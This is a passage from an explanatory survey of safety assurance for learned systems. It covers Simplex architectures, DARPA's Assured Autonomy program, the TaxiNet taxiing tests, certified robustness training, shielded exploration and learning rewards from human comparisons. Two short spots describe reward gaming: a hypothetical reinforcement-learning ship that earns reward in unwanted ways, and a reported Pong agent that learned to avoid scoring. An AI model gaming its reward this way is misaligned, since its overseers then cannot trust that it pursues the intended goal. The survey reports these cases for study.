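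In the original Simplex design, the backup kept control permanently once it had taken over. SOTER lets the unverified controller resume. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) does too, and also retrains the neural network during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation, so the backup can also be a neural network. Simplex remains a standard choice, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on it because complete verification of realistic learned systems "remains out of reach".

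### Proofs, tests and statistical bounds

Of these methods, only Simplex yields a proof of safety, and the proof holds only if its assumptions about sensors, timing and the vehicle's motion are true. Falsification, with or without Scenic and VerifAI, only tests the system. A counterexample proves that the simulated system can fail, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the system is safe. Retraining on counterexamples may improve a network without proving anything about it.

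Random simulation can support a statistical bound on the failure rate, which is weaker than a proof but stronger than a search that finds no failures. If 1,000 drives sampled at random from a Scenic program all succeed, engineers can say with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.3% of drives from that program would succeed. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one drive in a million would fail, they would need about 6.9 million drives without a failure. The sample must be random, so drives that a falsifier picked for their low scores don't count.

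In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) use VerifAI and Scenic to reduce the number of simulations. They ran a neural network driver 1,000 times on each of four pieces of road: a straight, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. They then used the results to estimate how it would do on longer routes. For a straight road followed by an intersection, they estimated that it would obey a rule against driving slowly for too long 70.7% of the time, compared with 67.5% when they simulated the whole route. Most of their other estimates were also close, but one was off by almost 12 percentage points.

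*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines statistical bounds with proofs. Its example is an emergency brake that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three readings. The makers of the radar and laser guarantee their accuracy under certain conditions, such as no rain or snow for the laser. If two of the three readings are within a given range, the median is too, so it stays in the range of the radar and laser readings even if the camera is completely wrong. Vin and colleagues proved this property of the median in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

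The conditions for both guarantees held in 35% of the simulated situations, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could state with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system for the same time without the proofs gave a lower bound of 91.55%.

Vin and colleagues left the difference between simulation and reality to future work. In this example, they modeled the camera system as the true distance plus random noise instead of running a neural network. Even in simulation, their bound allows the car to get too close in about one case in 18.

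## What did DARPA's Assured Autonomy program do?

DARPA paid for part of the Berkeley group's work on whole vehicles through Assured Autonomy, a program it announced in August 2017. Sandeep Neema, the program manager, wanted tools to show that a vehicle is safe even if some of its parts learn, and to keep checking this while the vehicle is in use. DARPA planned three phases from 2018 to 2022.

### Evidence with conditions attached

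Engineers often justify a safety-critical system with an assurance case. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for possible applicants, describes this as a chain of reasoning that uses evidence to establish a claim. For a car with electronic brakes, the main claim might be that the car stops soon enough after the driver presses the pedal. Engineers divide this into smaller claims, such as ones about the pedal sensor and the brakes, until they can support each one with a test, a simulation or a proof.

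Neema compares such a car with one that uses a neural network to monitor the road and brakes automatically to avoid a collision. Engineers could assure the safety of the first car but not the second.

Test driving alone would take too long. Neema cites a RAND Corporation estimate of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. The estimate is for 100 autonomous cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, to show that they cause 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. DARPA (2017) said in its announcement that simulation can reduce the number of physical trials but gives very little confidence about rare, serious failures.

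According to DARPA's web page for the program, *Assured Autonomy*, existing methods assume that a system "does not learn and evolve" once it is in use. If the system learns something new, earlier test reports and proofs may no longer apply. This is less of a problem for many systems, because engineers often train a network in advance and then leave it unchanged, though distributional shift can still affect it.

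Neema's answer was "conditional evidence", which supports a claim only while certain conditions hold. The vehicle therefore has to check those conditions as it operates. DARPA called the aim "continual assurance". Engineers first give a provisional assurance that the system is safe and works correctly, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance as the system and its surroundings change. The Berkeley proposal had the same basic design, a guarantee that depends on assumptions the car can monitor. Assured Autonomy added the assurance case, which would combine many such guarantees and track which still applied.

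### The four technical areas

DARPA divided the work among four kinds of teams:

- **Design for assurance:** tools that model, verify and simulate a system with learned parts, and produce conditional evidence about it.
- **Assurance monitoring and control:** learning methods that respect safety limits, and runtime monitors that enforce those limits or detect when incoming data no longer resemble the training data.
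- **Dynamic assurance:** assurance cases that a computer can re-evaluate while the vehicle is operating.
- **Integration and experimentation platforms:** vehicles, simulators and test problems for the other teams.

The teams that supplied the platforms could not also develop the assurance tools. DARPA wanted two platforms so it could check that the tools were not specific to one kind of vehicle.

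Neema illustrated the plan with an imaginary autonomous ship. In Phase 1, the ship would recognize other vessels with a trained classifier and obey COLREGS, the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. In Phase 2, it would use reinforcement learning or imitation to learn the tactics of an evading vessel and choose its own course. In Phase 3, it would also learn how both ships move, and the teams would have to build an assurance case for trailing the other vessel.

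Under COLREGS, a ship under engine power must normally keep out of the way of a sailing boat. Suppose the assurance case includes the claim that the autonomous ship does this. With some invented numbers, one piece of evidence could pass through the program as follows:

1. The platform team supplies a simulated ship and a scenario in which a sailing boat crosses its path.
2. The design team finds that the classifier misses at most 1% of sailing boats, provided that visibility is at least 2 km and the images resemble the training images. It also proves that the ship turns in time if it recognizes the boat. Its tools turn the two conditions on the classifier into a monitor.
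3. The monitoring team installs this monitor on the ship. When fog reduces visibility to 500 m, the monitor reports that a condition has failed, and a guard program slows the ship down.
4. The dynamic assurance team's software had supported the claim with a failure rate of at most 1% per encounter. In the fog, that figure no longer applies, so the software withdraws the claim. It now relies on a different one, that the ship is slow enough to stop for anything its radar detects, which needs evidence of its own.
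5. The platform team runs the whole system and checks that the assurance case changes when it should.

The monitor is a weak point in this scheme. If it fails to detect the fog, the assurance case will still look valid. It also usually cannot determine whether the classifier is still labeling images correctly. Amodei and colleagues described the same difficulty with covariate shift.

### The targets

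Neema gave applicants a table of possible targets, marked as an illustration, and asked them to propose measures suited to their own methods.

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions | More than 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learning-enabled components | Not possible | 1–2, low complexity | 2–4, medium | 4–6, high |
| Monitoring overhead | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
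| Pieces of conditional evidence | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 of that | 0.01 of that | 0.001 of that |

State dimensions are the quantities that change in a model, such as a ship's speed and heading. If a verifier divided each quantity into ten ranges, the first target of 20 dimensions would give 10²⁰ combinations, and the last target of 100 would give 10¹⁰⁰. A tool that listed every combination could not meet even the first target.

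The last row is just as ambitious, with physical trials cut to between 10 and 100 by Phase 3. Even 100 random trials without a failure would show, with 99.9% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 7%, so nearly all the assurance would have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors.

### Contracts and teams

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists the program's budget as $15.7 million for fiscal year 2018 and $17.5 million for 2019. DARPA requested $25.6 million for 2020, when it expected to speed up development and run tests on several vehicles.

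The values of three of the larger contracts are public. Two are in HigherGov, a database of government contracts, under *FA875018C0089* and *FA875018C0092*. AFCEA's *Air Force Research Laboratory Examining Autonomous Cyber Systems* gives the third. DARPA received 34 offers in the competition.

| Contractor | Value in 2018 | Later maximum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRL Laboratories | $9,961,662 | $12,613,504 | Evidence tools, monitors and dynamic assurance cases |
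| Rockwell Collins (later Collins Aerospace) | $7,783,517 | – | System architecture and analysis |
| Vanderbilt University | $7,196,463 | $9,917,853 | Integrated design tools and reusable components |

The three contracts were worth $24.9 million at the start. DARPA originally expected all three to end in spring 2022, but the Vanderbilt and HRL contracts ran until August and September 2024. HRL had about $1.5 million of its maximum left over.

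The program also supported the Berkeley researchers and SAIL (2018), a research group at Imperial College London. *Assured Learning* describes a project by the software company Galois and four universities. The team planned to use abstract interpretation during training to make networks provably correct, and to generate tests from a symbolic model of the network and its surroundings. If a monitor found that a design assumption had failed, the system would reassess its level of assurance and then warn the user or change its behavior. The research institute SRI International developed TrinityAI. SRI's *DARPA Assured Autonomy* lists TrinityAI's aims as resistance to adversarial attacks, decisions that people can interpret and audit, and trustworthiness in teams of people and machines.

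Many of the researchers already worked on verification. SoS-VO's *Program Agenda*, for a conference in Annapolis in May 2018, lists Neema as giving the opening talk on Assured Autonomy. Speakers from SRI and Galois followed, and then Clark Barrett of Stanford, one of the developers of Reluplex, spoke on formally verified neural networks. In 2019, with DARPA support, Barrett and his colleagues published Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that handles more kinds of networks and can divide a problem among several processors.

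Another of the program's teams, at the University of Pennsylvania, developed Verisig, a verifier for physical systems controlled by neural networks. Verisig works on networks with the smooth sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which a verifier cannot split into linear cases as it can a ReLU. It represents σ(x) as the exact value that a quantity g reaches after one unit of time if g starts at 1/2 and changes at the rate x·g·(1 − g). The whole network then becomes a series of such processes, which an existing tool for hybrid systems can analyze together with the vehicle's motion. Verisig can therefore check the vehicle's behavior over time, which Reluplex could not do for ACAS Xu.

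### The aircraft taxiing study

The program's most detailed public results concern TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering a plane along a runway. A neural network estimates the plane's position and heading from camera images, and a handwritten program steers, as in the taxiing system that Păsăreanu and colleagues later analyzed.

An error in these estimates can turn the plane the wrong way. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), which studies the same task, uses the steering rule φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where φ is the steering angle, p is the estimated distance from the line in meters and θ is the estimated heading error in degrees. If the plane is 1 m to the right of the line and pointing parallel to it, the rule should steer it 0.74 degrees to the left. If the network estimates that the plane is 1 m to the left, the rule steers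 it 0.74 degrees to the right, farther from the line.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, the Berkeley toolkit for finding failures in simulation. The X-Plane flight simulator produced the images and modeled the plane's movement. Boeing's main requirement was that the plane always stay within 1.5 m of the center line, or G (d ≤ 1.5), where d is the distance from the line in meters. The researchers also wanted to test starting positions up to 8 m from the line, but starting more than 1.5 m away would break this requirement immediately. For those tests, they required the plane to come within 1.5 m of the line during the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

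The researchers varied the plane's position along and across the runway, its heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Boeing had not told them which images it had used for training, so they did not know in advance where the network might be weak. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55% of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway completely in 9.1%. The researchers had chosen starting positions from which the plane could always reach the line in time.

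The researchers plotted the results against each variable to find the causes. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings. But it sometimes failed on clear afternoons too. In the afternoon images, the researchers noticed the plane's own shadow moving across the runway, and under clouds the shadow was much fainter. They repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows turned off in the simulator, and the irregular afternoon results disappeared.

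To find out which part of TaxiNet caused the failures, Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the plane's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The plane met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all of these failures, and the steering program could handle the same situations when given accurate inputs.

The researchers then retrained the network on new images, without making the training set larger.

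| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New scenes spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New scenes with more from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from covering a wider range of ordinary conditions. Adding images of the intersection improved the network's performance there, but the plane still usually strayed several meters from the line, and the network got worse on the rest of the runway.

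Adding failures to an existing training set helped even less. The researchers further trained the network that had reached 82%, using 20% more images. Its success rate rose to 85% when the added images showed general scenes, stayed at 82% when they resembled its known failures, and fell to 73% when they showed only the intersection. Counterexamples had clearly improved the network in the earlier experiment on detecting cars, but the TaxiNet results suggest that this benefit depends on how the added images change the balance of the training set, which was also a concern in the Berkeley proposal.

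Fremont and colleagues called a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, and noted that TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to use. The percentages depend on the starting positions and weather the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often a plane would fail in ordinary taxiing.

Other researchers used the taxiing task to study different kinds of assurance. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* sought to prove that the plane stays on the runway and moves toward its center. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) and *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) tried to measure how much assurance engineers can have. The network in these two papers had about 100 layers and more than two million parameters, while the one Păsăreanu and colleagues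 used had 24 layers. Păsăreanu and colleagues also used an 8 m limit, more than five times Boeing's limit in the Berkeley study. Because of these differences, a result for one version of the task does not necessarily apply to another.

### Demonstrations on vehicles

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on the program's 18-month first phase. Teams from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing in simulation and on a small test aircraft. While the aircraft was taxiing, their software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the researchers added noise to the camera feed or blocked it, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. This demonstrated the program's basic idea, because the software detected that the camera was no longer reliable and changed the aircraft's behavior.

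HRL worked with the US Army on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. A learned program classified each point measured by the vehicle's laser scanner as ground or not ground so that the vehicle could avoid obstacles. HRL used mathematical models with computer-checked proofs, and a monitor that measured how far the real system departed from the model. DARPA reported that the learned program satisfied "mathematical correctness properties" and did much better than an earlier system, but didn't specify the properties or the size of the improvement.

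Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that had to inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map. Vanderbilt's toolchain, ALC, covered every step from modeling the system and collecting data to training, testing and verifying its learned parts. The vehicle needed less time and energy than before, and could do in one mission what would normally have taken several. These are mainly performance improvements, and by themselves they are not evidence that the vehicle was safer.

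DARPA said the aircraft teams' methods could "provably" improve safety. That word is too strong for VerifAI's part in the work, which was simulation and retraining. Neema was more cautious, saying that important work remained before anyone could use these technologies outside the program. Phase 2 was to cover more hazards and make the systems cope better with changes in their surroundings.

### How the results compare with the targets

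The teams had a test aircraft and an Army vehicle operating by the end of Phase 1, earlier than in Neema's illustrative schedule for an imaginary ship. In that schedule, the first two phases ended in simulations, and a physical demonstration came only in Phase 3. The teams' tasks were much simpler than the ship's, though, which was to trail a vessel that is trying to escape.

The first two rows of the target table allow a rough comparison with TaxiNet. It had one learned component, within the one or two suggested for Phase 1. But both *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* and Păsăreanu and colleagues described the plane's state with only two numbers, while the Phase 1 target was 20. The comparison is rough because the camera images add a great deal of complexity that the number of state dimensions doesn't reflect.

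DARPA's report on Phase 1 has no figures for monitoring overhead, conditional evidence or the number of physical trials saved. The TaxiNet study replaced thousands of physical runs with simulated ones, which made finding failures much cheaper. It did not establish that a few dozen physical trials would be enough to approve a system, and there was no reason to try while 14% of simulated runs still failed.

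After Phase 1, DARPA made many of the program's tools public. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal* (2021) explains how they were meant to fit together. Engineers analyze the system's behavior with verification and simulation, and monitors then keep it "within or close to" the behavior they analyzed. The engineers use an assurance case to argue that they have identified and reduced the main hazards. A proof about the analyzed behavior does not automatically cover behavior that is only close to it.

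The program's summary, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, also mentions a neural network verification competition and a new community of researchers and practitioners "in AI safety". DARPA used the term to mean the safety of vehicles and other physical systems with learned components.

### Objectives and the successor program

Neema's main concern was unpredictable behavior. DARPA's announcement, its program page and Neema's briefing do not mention misaligned objectives or AI systems more general than those that control vehicles. In an interview with C4ISRNET, a defense news site, Neema emphasized navigation and collision avoidance. According to the article, people would define the mission, and the vehicle would decide only how to maneuver to complete it. Neema said that even for this limited purpose, "providing comprehensive proofs is really hard".

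Taking the mission as given made the problem easier but limited what an assurance case could show. In the second phase of the ship example, the assurance case was supposed to show that a ship using reinforcement learning still obeys COLREGS. A ship that found an unwanted way to earn reward without breaking those rules would satisfy the assurance case.

DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's testing office, still listed the program that May, now under William Martin. In June, DARPA invited proposals for what became its closest successor, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). Neema developed both programs, according to DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema*. CSIAC lists ANSR under a later manager, Alvaro Velasquez. ANSR combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit facts and rules. It aims to change learned components so that they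 are easier to trust, whereas Assured Autonomy had mostly tried to build assurance around them. Researchers were still publishing ANSR-funded work in 2025.

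## Which problems did both groups work on?

Machine learning researchers and verification researchers both worked on image classifiers that withstand small changes to their input, on agents that explore without doing damage, and on learning what people want by asking them to compare two examples. Some machine learning researchers began proving properties of neural networks, and some verification researchers began training agents and learning goals from people. During the same years, DARPA mostly paid verification researchers to study learned components.

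### Training networks to be provable

In 2017 the standard defense against adversarial examples was adversarial training, in which an attack alters each training image to try to fool the network, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. But the attack may miss the worst alteration. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) includes an example with a handwritten "eight". A strong attack, with 200 steps from each of ten starting points, found no small change to the image that fooled the network, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network classify it as a "two".

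Certified training replaces the attack with a bound. The trainer computes a limit on how badly the network could do under any allowed change, then adjusts the network to lower that limit. Gowal and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, computed it with interval bounds, the same simple method that failed on the two-ReLU network. Their training loss is

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y).

Here y is the correct label, z is the network's list of scores for the original image, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer. ẑ is the list of worst-case scores, with the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible for every other label. κ sets the balance between the two terms.

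Suppose there are only two labels, and the network gives an image of an eight a score of 5 for "eight" and 2 for "two". The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.05. If the allowed changes to the image could move the score for "eight" between 3 and 7 and the score for "two" between 0 and 4, the worst case is 3 for "eight" and 4 for "two". The worst-case loss is ln(1 + e), or about 1.31, and with κ = 1/2 the total is about 0.68. Most of that total comes from the worst-case loss, so training will mainly push the two ranges apart. Once they no longer overlap, the network provably answers "eight" for every allowed change.

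Training on the full worst-case loss from the start doesn't work well, so Gowal and colleagues began with ordinary training and gradually increased both the allowed change to the input and the weight of the worst-case term.

Two research groups had already trained networks with more elaborate bounds. Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written "Concrete Problems", belonged to one of them. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, studied networks with a single hidden layer. Let f(x) be the amount by which a wrong label's score exceeds the right one's for image x, so that a positive value means a mistake. If each pixel can change by at most ε, then for any altered image x′,

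f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁,

where ‖∇f‖₁ adds up how steeply f responds to each pixel, and the maximum is over all the allowed images. That maximum is too hard to compute exactly, because it depends on which hidden units are on, and their networks had 500 of them. Raghunathan and colleagues replaced it with a semidefinite program, an optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently and whose answer is never too low. They then added this bound to the training loss as a penalty.

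In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter confined each ReLU between straight lines, which turns the search for the worst case into a linear program. Solving one for every training image would take far too long. But every linear program has a "dual" problem, and any valid solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives a correct bound on the worst case. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. Their method works for multilayer networks, including convolutional ones.

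The table gives provable error rates, the share of test images for which nobody could rule out a wrong answer. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 of small color photographs in ten categories. The column headings give the largest allowed change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows come from later work. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main methods under equal conditions, and the table shows their best result for each column. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combined interval bounds with knowledge transferred from a second, adversarially trained network.

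| Source | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | 5.82% | – | – | – |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 35% | – | – | – |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2.23% | 8.05% | 49.98% | 67.96% |
| Mao and colleagues | 1.48% | 6.05% | 35.59% | 64.59% |
| Melis and colleagues | 1.47% | 6.02% | 34.92% | 64.16% |

Interval bounds did surprisingly well, given that they are the loosest of the three. One reason is that they are fast to compute. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with interval bounds and two minutes with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method, so Gowal and colleagues could train bigger networks and try more settings. The larger reason is that the network adapts to the bound during training. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255, interval bounds alone gave their trained network a provable error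 rate of 68.44%, and an exact solver with ten minutes per image lowered this only to 67.96%.

Raghunathan and colleagues found the same effect when they swapped bounds with Wong and Kolter. Their own network had a provable error rate of 35% under the semidefinite bound and 99% under the linear one. Wong and Kolter's network, which was the same size, had a rate of 26% under the linear bound and 93% under the semidefinite one. Each network's robustness could be proved mainly by the method used to train it. Raghunathan and colleagues compared this to writing a program so that it can be verified. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), by the same three researchers, introduced a tighter bound that gave useful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

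Later researchers kept returning to interval bounds. According to Mao and colleagues, tighter bounds often make training worse because the loss then changes abruptly with small changes in the network's parameters, which makes it hard to minimize.

### The price of a proof

Certified networks are much less accurate on ordinary images than networks trained in the usual way. Mao and colleagues used a standard network that classifies 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training. The best certified version for changes of 8/255 classifies 54% of unaltered images correctly and is provably right on 35%. With the better of two adversarial training methods, the same network is right on 79% of unaltered images and 42% of images under strong attack, but a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not prove it robust on any of the first ten. An engineer therefore has to choose between a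 network that is probably more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images and one that comes with a proof.

Progress on the larger changes has almost stopped. When Mao and colleagues tuned plain interval training properly, it was provably right on 35.28% of images, compared with 35.41% for the best of the newer methods. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) also found only marginal gains at this size of change since interval training began, though newer methods help with smaller changes. They criticize the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. Every method did worse when they chose settings on separate images, so the published figures are somewhat too high.

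Large photographs with many categories are harder still. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on shrunken ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories and proved that its error rate was at most 93.87% for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. That is better than always giving the same answer, which would be wrong 99.9% of the time, but the network misclassified 84% of the photographs even when they were unaltered.

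Another approach builds the limit into the network's design. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to construct networks whose scores can change by no more than L times the change in the input, measured as the Euclidean distance between the two images. If the top score leads the next one by m, no change smaller than m/(L√2) can alter the answer. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.7, the answer is safe within a distance of about 0.49. The proof requires only one run of the network and one division. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this design to a billion parameters. Its results are for distances such as 36/255, which are not comparable to the per-pixel changes in the table. A change of that size spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would move each value by less than 1/255. Making the networks larger kept improving ordinary accuracy but lowered provable accuracy, so the researchers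 added artificially generated training images to counter this.

All these proofs establish that an answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network misclassifies an image with high confidence, a certificate guarantees only that it gives the same wrong answer for nearby images.

The two papers that started this work drew on verification research, but not on either 2016 agenda. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang discuss Reluplex and Huang's method at some length, and rule out such solvers for training because each step would need a separate search that can take hours. Wong and Kolter note that a verifier by Rüdiger Ehlers had already bounded ReLUs with the same straight lines, as one step in an exact search. They also had DARPA funding, from an award for young faculty. Neither paper cites the Berkeley proposal or "Concrete Problems", though Steinhardt had helped write the latter.

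Verification tools have since become a routine part of certified training. Kaulen and colleagues measured their networks with α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition that Kaulen helps run. The two fields' methods have probably merged more completely on this problem than on any other.

### Exploring without doing damage

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a program called a shield, which sits between a reinforcement learning agent and its environment to make exploration safe. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The researchers included Ehlers and Scott Niekum, who works on robot learning.

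Engineers state a safety rule in temporal logic and supply a finite model of how the surroundings might respond to each action, and an algorithm builds the shield from these. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move. It finds every state from which the controller can obey the rule forever, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

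One of their test problems is a water tank. Suppose the tank holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run out. Each second, an open valve adds 1 or 2 liters, and users draw off at most 1. To protect the valve, the controller must wait at least three seconds between switches. In that time the level could rise by 6 liters with the valve open or fall by 3 with it closed, so the shield allows the controller to open the valve only at 94 liters or below and close it only at 3 liters or above. After three seconds, the valve may stay open for another second only if the level is at most 98 liters, and stay closed only if it is at least 1. Within these limits the agent can learn any behavior, such as how to save energy.

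If the model covers everything the tank can do, the agent never breaks the rule, even on its first day of training. The proof does not depend on how the agent learns. The shield also needs no model of the reward or of how likely each event is. However, the model of the tank must be small enough for the algorithm to solve the game. The guarantee also fails if something happens that the model leaves out, such as a burst pipe that drains 5 liters a second.

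OpenAI's Safety Gym starts from the opposite assumption, that the agent knows nothing about its surroundings. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Simulated robots have to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards, which include fragile vases like the one in "Concrete Problems". A robot receives a reward for progress and, separately, a cost whenever it does something unsafe. It should collect as much reward as possible while keeping its average total cost per episode below a limit d:

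maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the robot's way of choosing actions, and J_R and J_C are its expected total reward and cost.

One way to solve this is to maximize J_R − λ(J_C − d) while repeatedly adjusting λ, the penalty per unit of J_C. The penalty rises when the robot exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below it, so the designer doesn't have to guess in advance how many points to deduct for a broken vase.

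Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 units per episode of 1,000 steps and trained the simpler robots for 10 million steps. If each unsafe step counts as one unit, a robot exactly at the limit throughout training would take about 250,000 unsafe steps. The limit applies only to the average, so a robot could go nine episodes without an unsafe step, accumulate 250 units in the tenth, and still meet it.

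In the experiments, robots without a limit earned more reward by ignoring the hazards. Methods with an adjustable penalty kept roughly to the limit but earned much less. Constrained policy optimization, an algorithm guaranteed in theory to nearly meet the limit at every update, exceeded it in almost all the environments because the practical version relies on approximations.

| | Shielding | Constrained reinforcement learning |
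|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | A safety rule and a model of every relevant response | A signal that registers harm when it happens, and a limit |
| During training | No violations, if the model is right | Many violations, from which the agent learns |
| After training | The same guarantee | An average cost that researchers measure by testing |
| Main difficulty | Building the model and solving the game | Harm that nobody can afford even once |

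Shielding is closer than Safety Gym to what Amodei and colleagues recommended in 2016. Their example was a quadcopter that tries new maneuvers only where a trusted policy can still rescue it. Safety Gym, which Amodei helped create, suits cases where nobody has the model that shielding needs, and mistakes such as breaking a vase do no harm in simulation. Both approaches keep the safety requirement separate from the reward, as a verifier keeps the property Φ separate from the system S.

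The two groups had little practical effect on each other at this stage. Alshiekh and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning algorithms inside their shields, which is how the method is supposed to work. Ray and colleagues tested five learning algorithms, none of them with a shield.

### Learning goals from comparisons

Both 2016 agendas faced the problem that people often cannot write down what they want. In the summer of 2017, members of both groups published nearly the same answer, about a month apart. The three people behind the Berkeley proposal wrote *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* with the roboticist Anca Dragan (Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia, 2017). Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both worked on "Concrete Problems", wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (Christiano, Leike and colleagues,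 2017).

In both methods, a person watches two short examples of behavior, A and B, and picks the better one. Both assume that the person has some reward function R in mind and usually, but not always, picks the example with more reward:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If the rewards are equal, the person picks each option half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the person picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The program then looks for the R that best explains the answers.

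Sadigh and colleagues define R as a weighted sum of features that an engineer has chosen. In their driving simulations, these include how well the car keeps to its lane, how fast it goes and how close it gets to other cars. The program only has to learn the weights. It keeps a probability distribution over them and designs each question to narrow that distribution as much as possible. For example, it might ask the person to choose between a faster drive and one that leaves more room around other cars. If the person picks the second, weights that strongly favor speed become less likely.

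The program searches the whole continuous range of possible drives for a pair where either answer would rule out many possible weights. The search is similar to falsification, except that it looks for an informative scene instead of a crash. In the ideal case, where the person never makes mistakes, each answer would halve the remaining possibilities, leaving about a millionth of them after 20 answers. Real answers are noisier, but the program has only a handful of weights to learn.

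Christiano and colleagues used a neural network for R, so nobody had to choose features. The network assigns a reward to each moment of a clip one or two seconds long, and R is the sum. An agent learns to earn this predicted reward through reinforcement learning while people continue to compare clips of its behavior. To choose the clips, the researchers trained several reward networks and picked the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

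Learning a reward function takes many more human answers when the function is a neural network than when it is a short list of weights. People made about 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for a typical Atari game. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. It would be hard to write a reward function for a backflip by hand.

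Neither method proves that the learned goal is the right one. If drivers care about something that is not among the Berkeley features, more answers will not reveal it. A neural network can represent a much wider range of goals, but its errors can be hard to see. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting new comparisons early in training, a Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies. Continuing to collect comparisons during training prevented this.

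The two papers were published at nearly the same time, so neither probably had much influence on the other. Both drew on earlier research into learning from preferences. A verifier could use the Berkeley reward more easily, because it is a short formula about speeds and distances. Christiano's version had far more influence on AI. Developers later adapted it to language models, and it became a standard part of training chatbots.

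### One team with both sets of methods

DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group is the clearest example of one team combining the two approaches. Its members had developed the interval training method, and in March 2019 they published a general statement of their aims. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defines a bug as any behavior that is inconsistent with a system's specification. Formal methods researchers would define it the same way, while machine learning researchers would more often report an error rate on test data.

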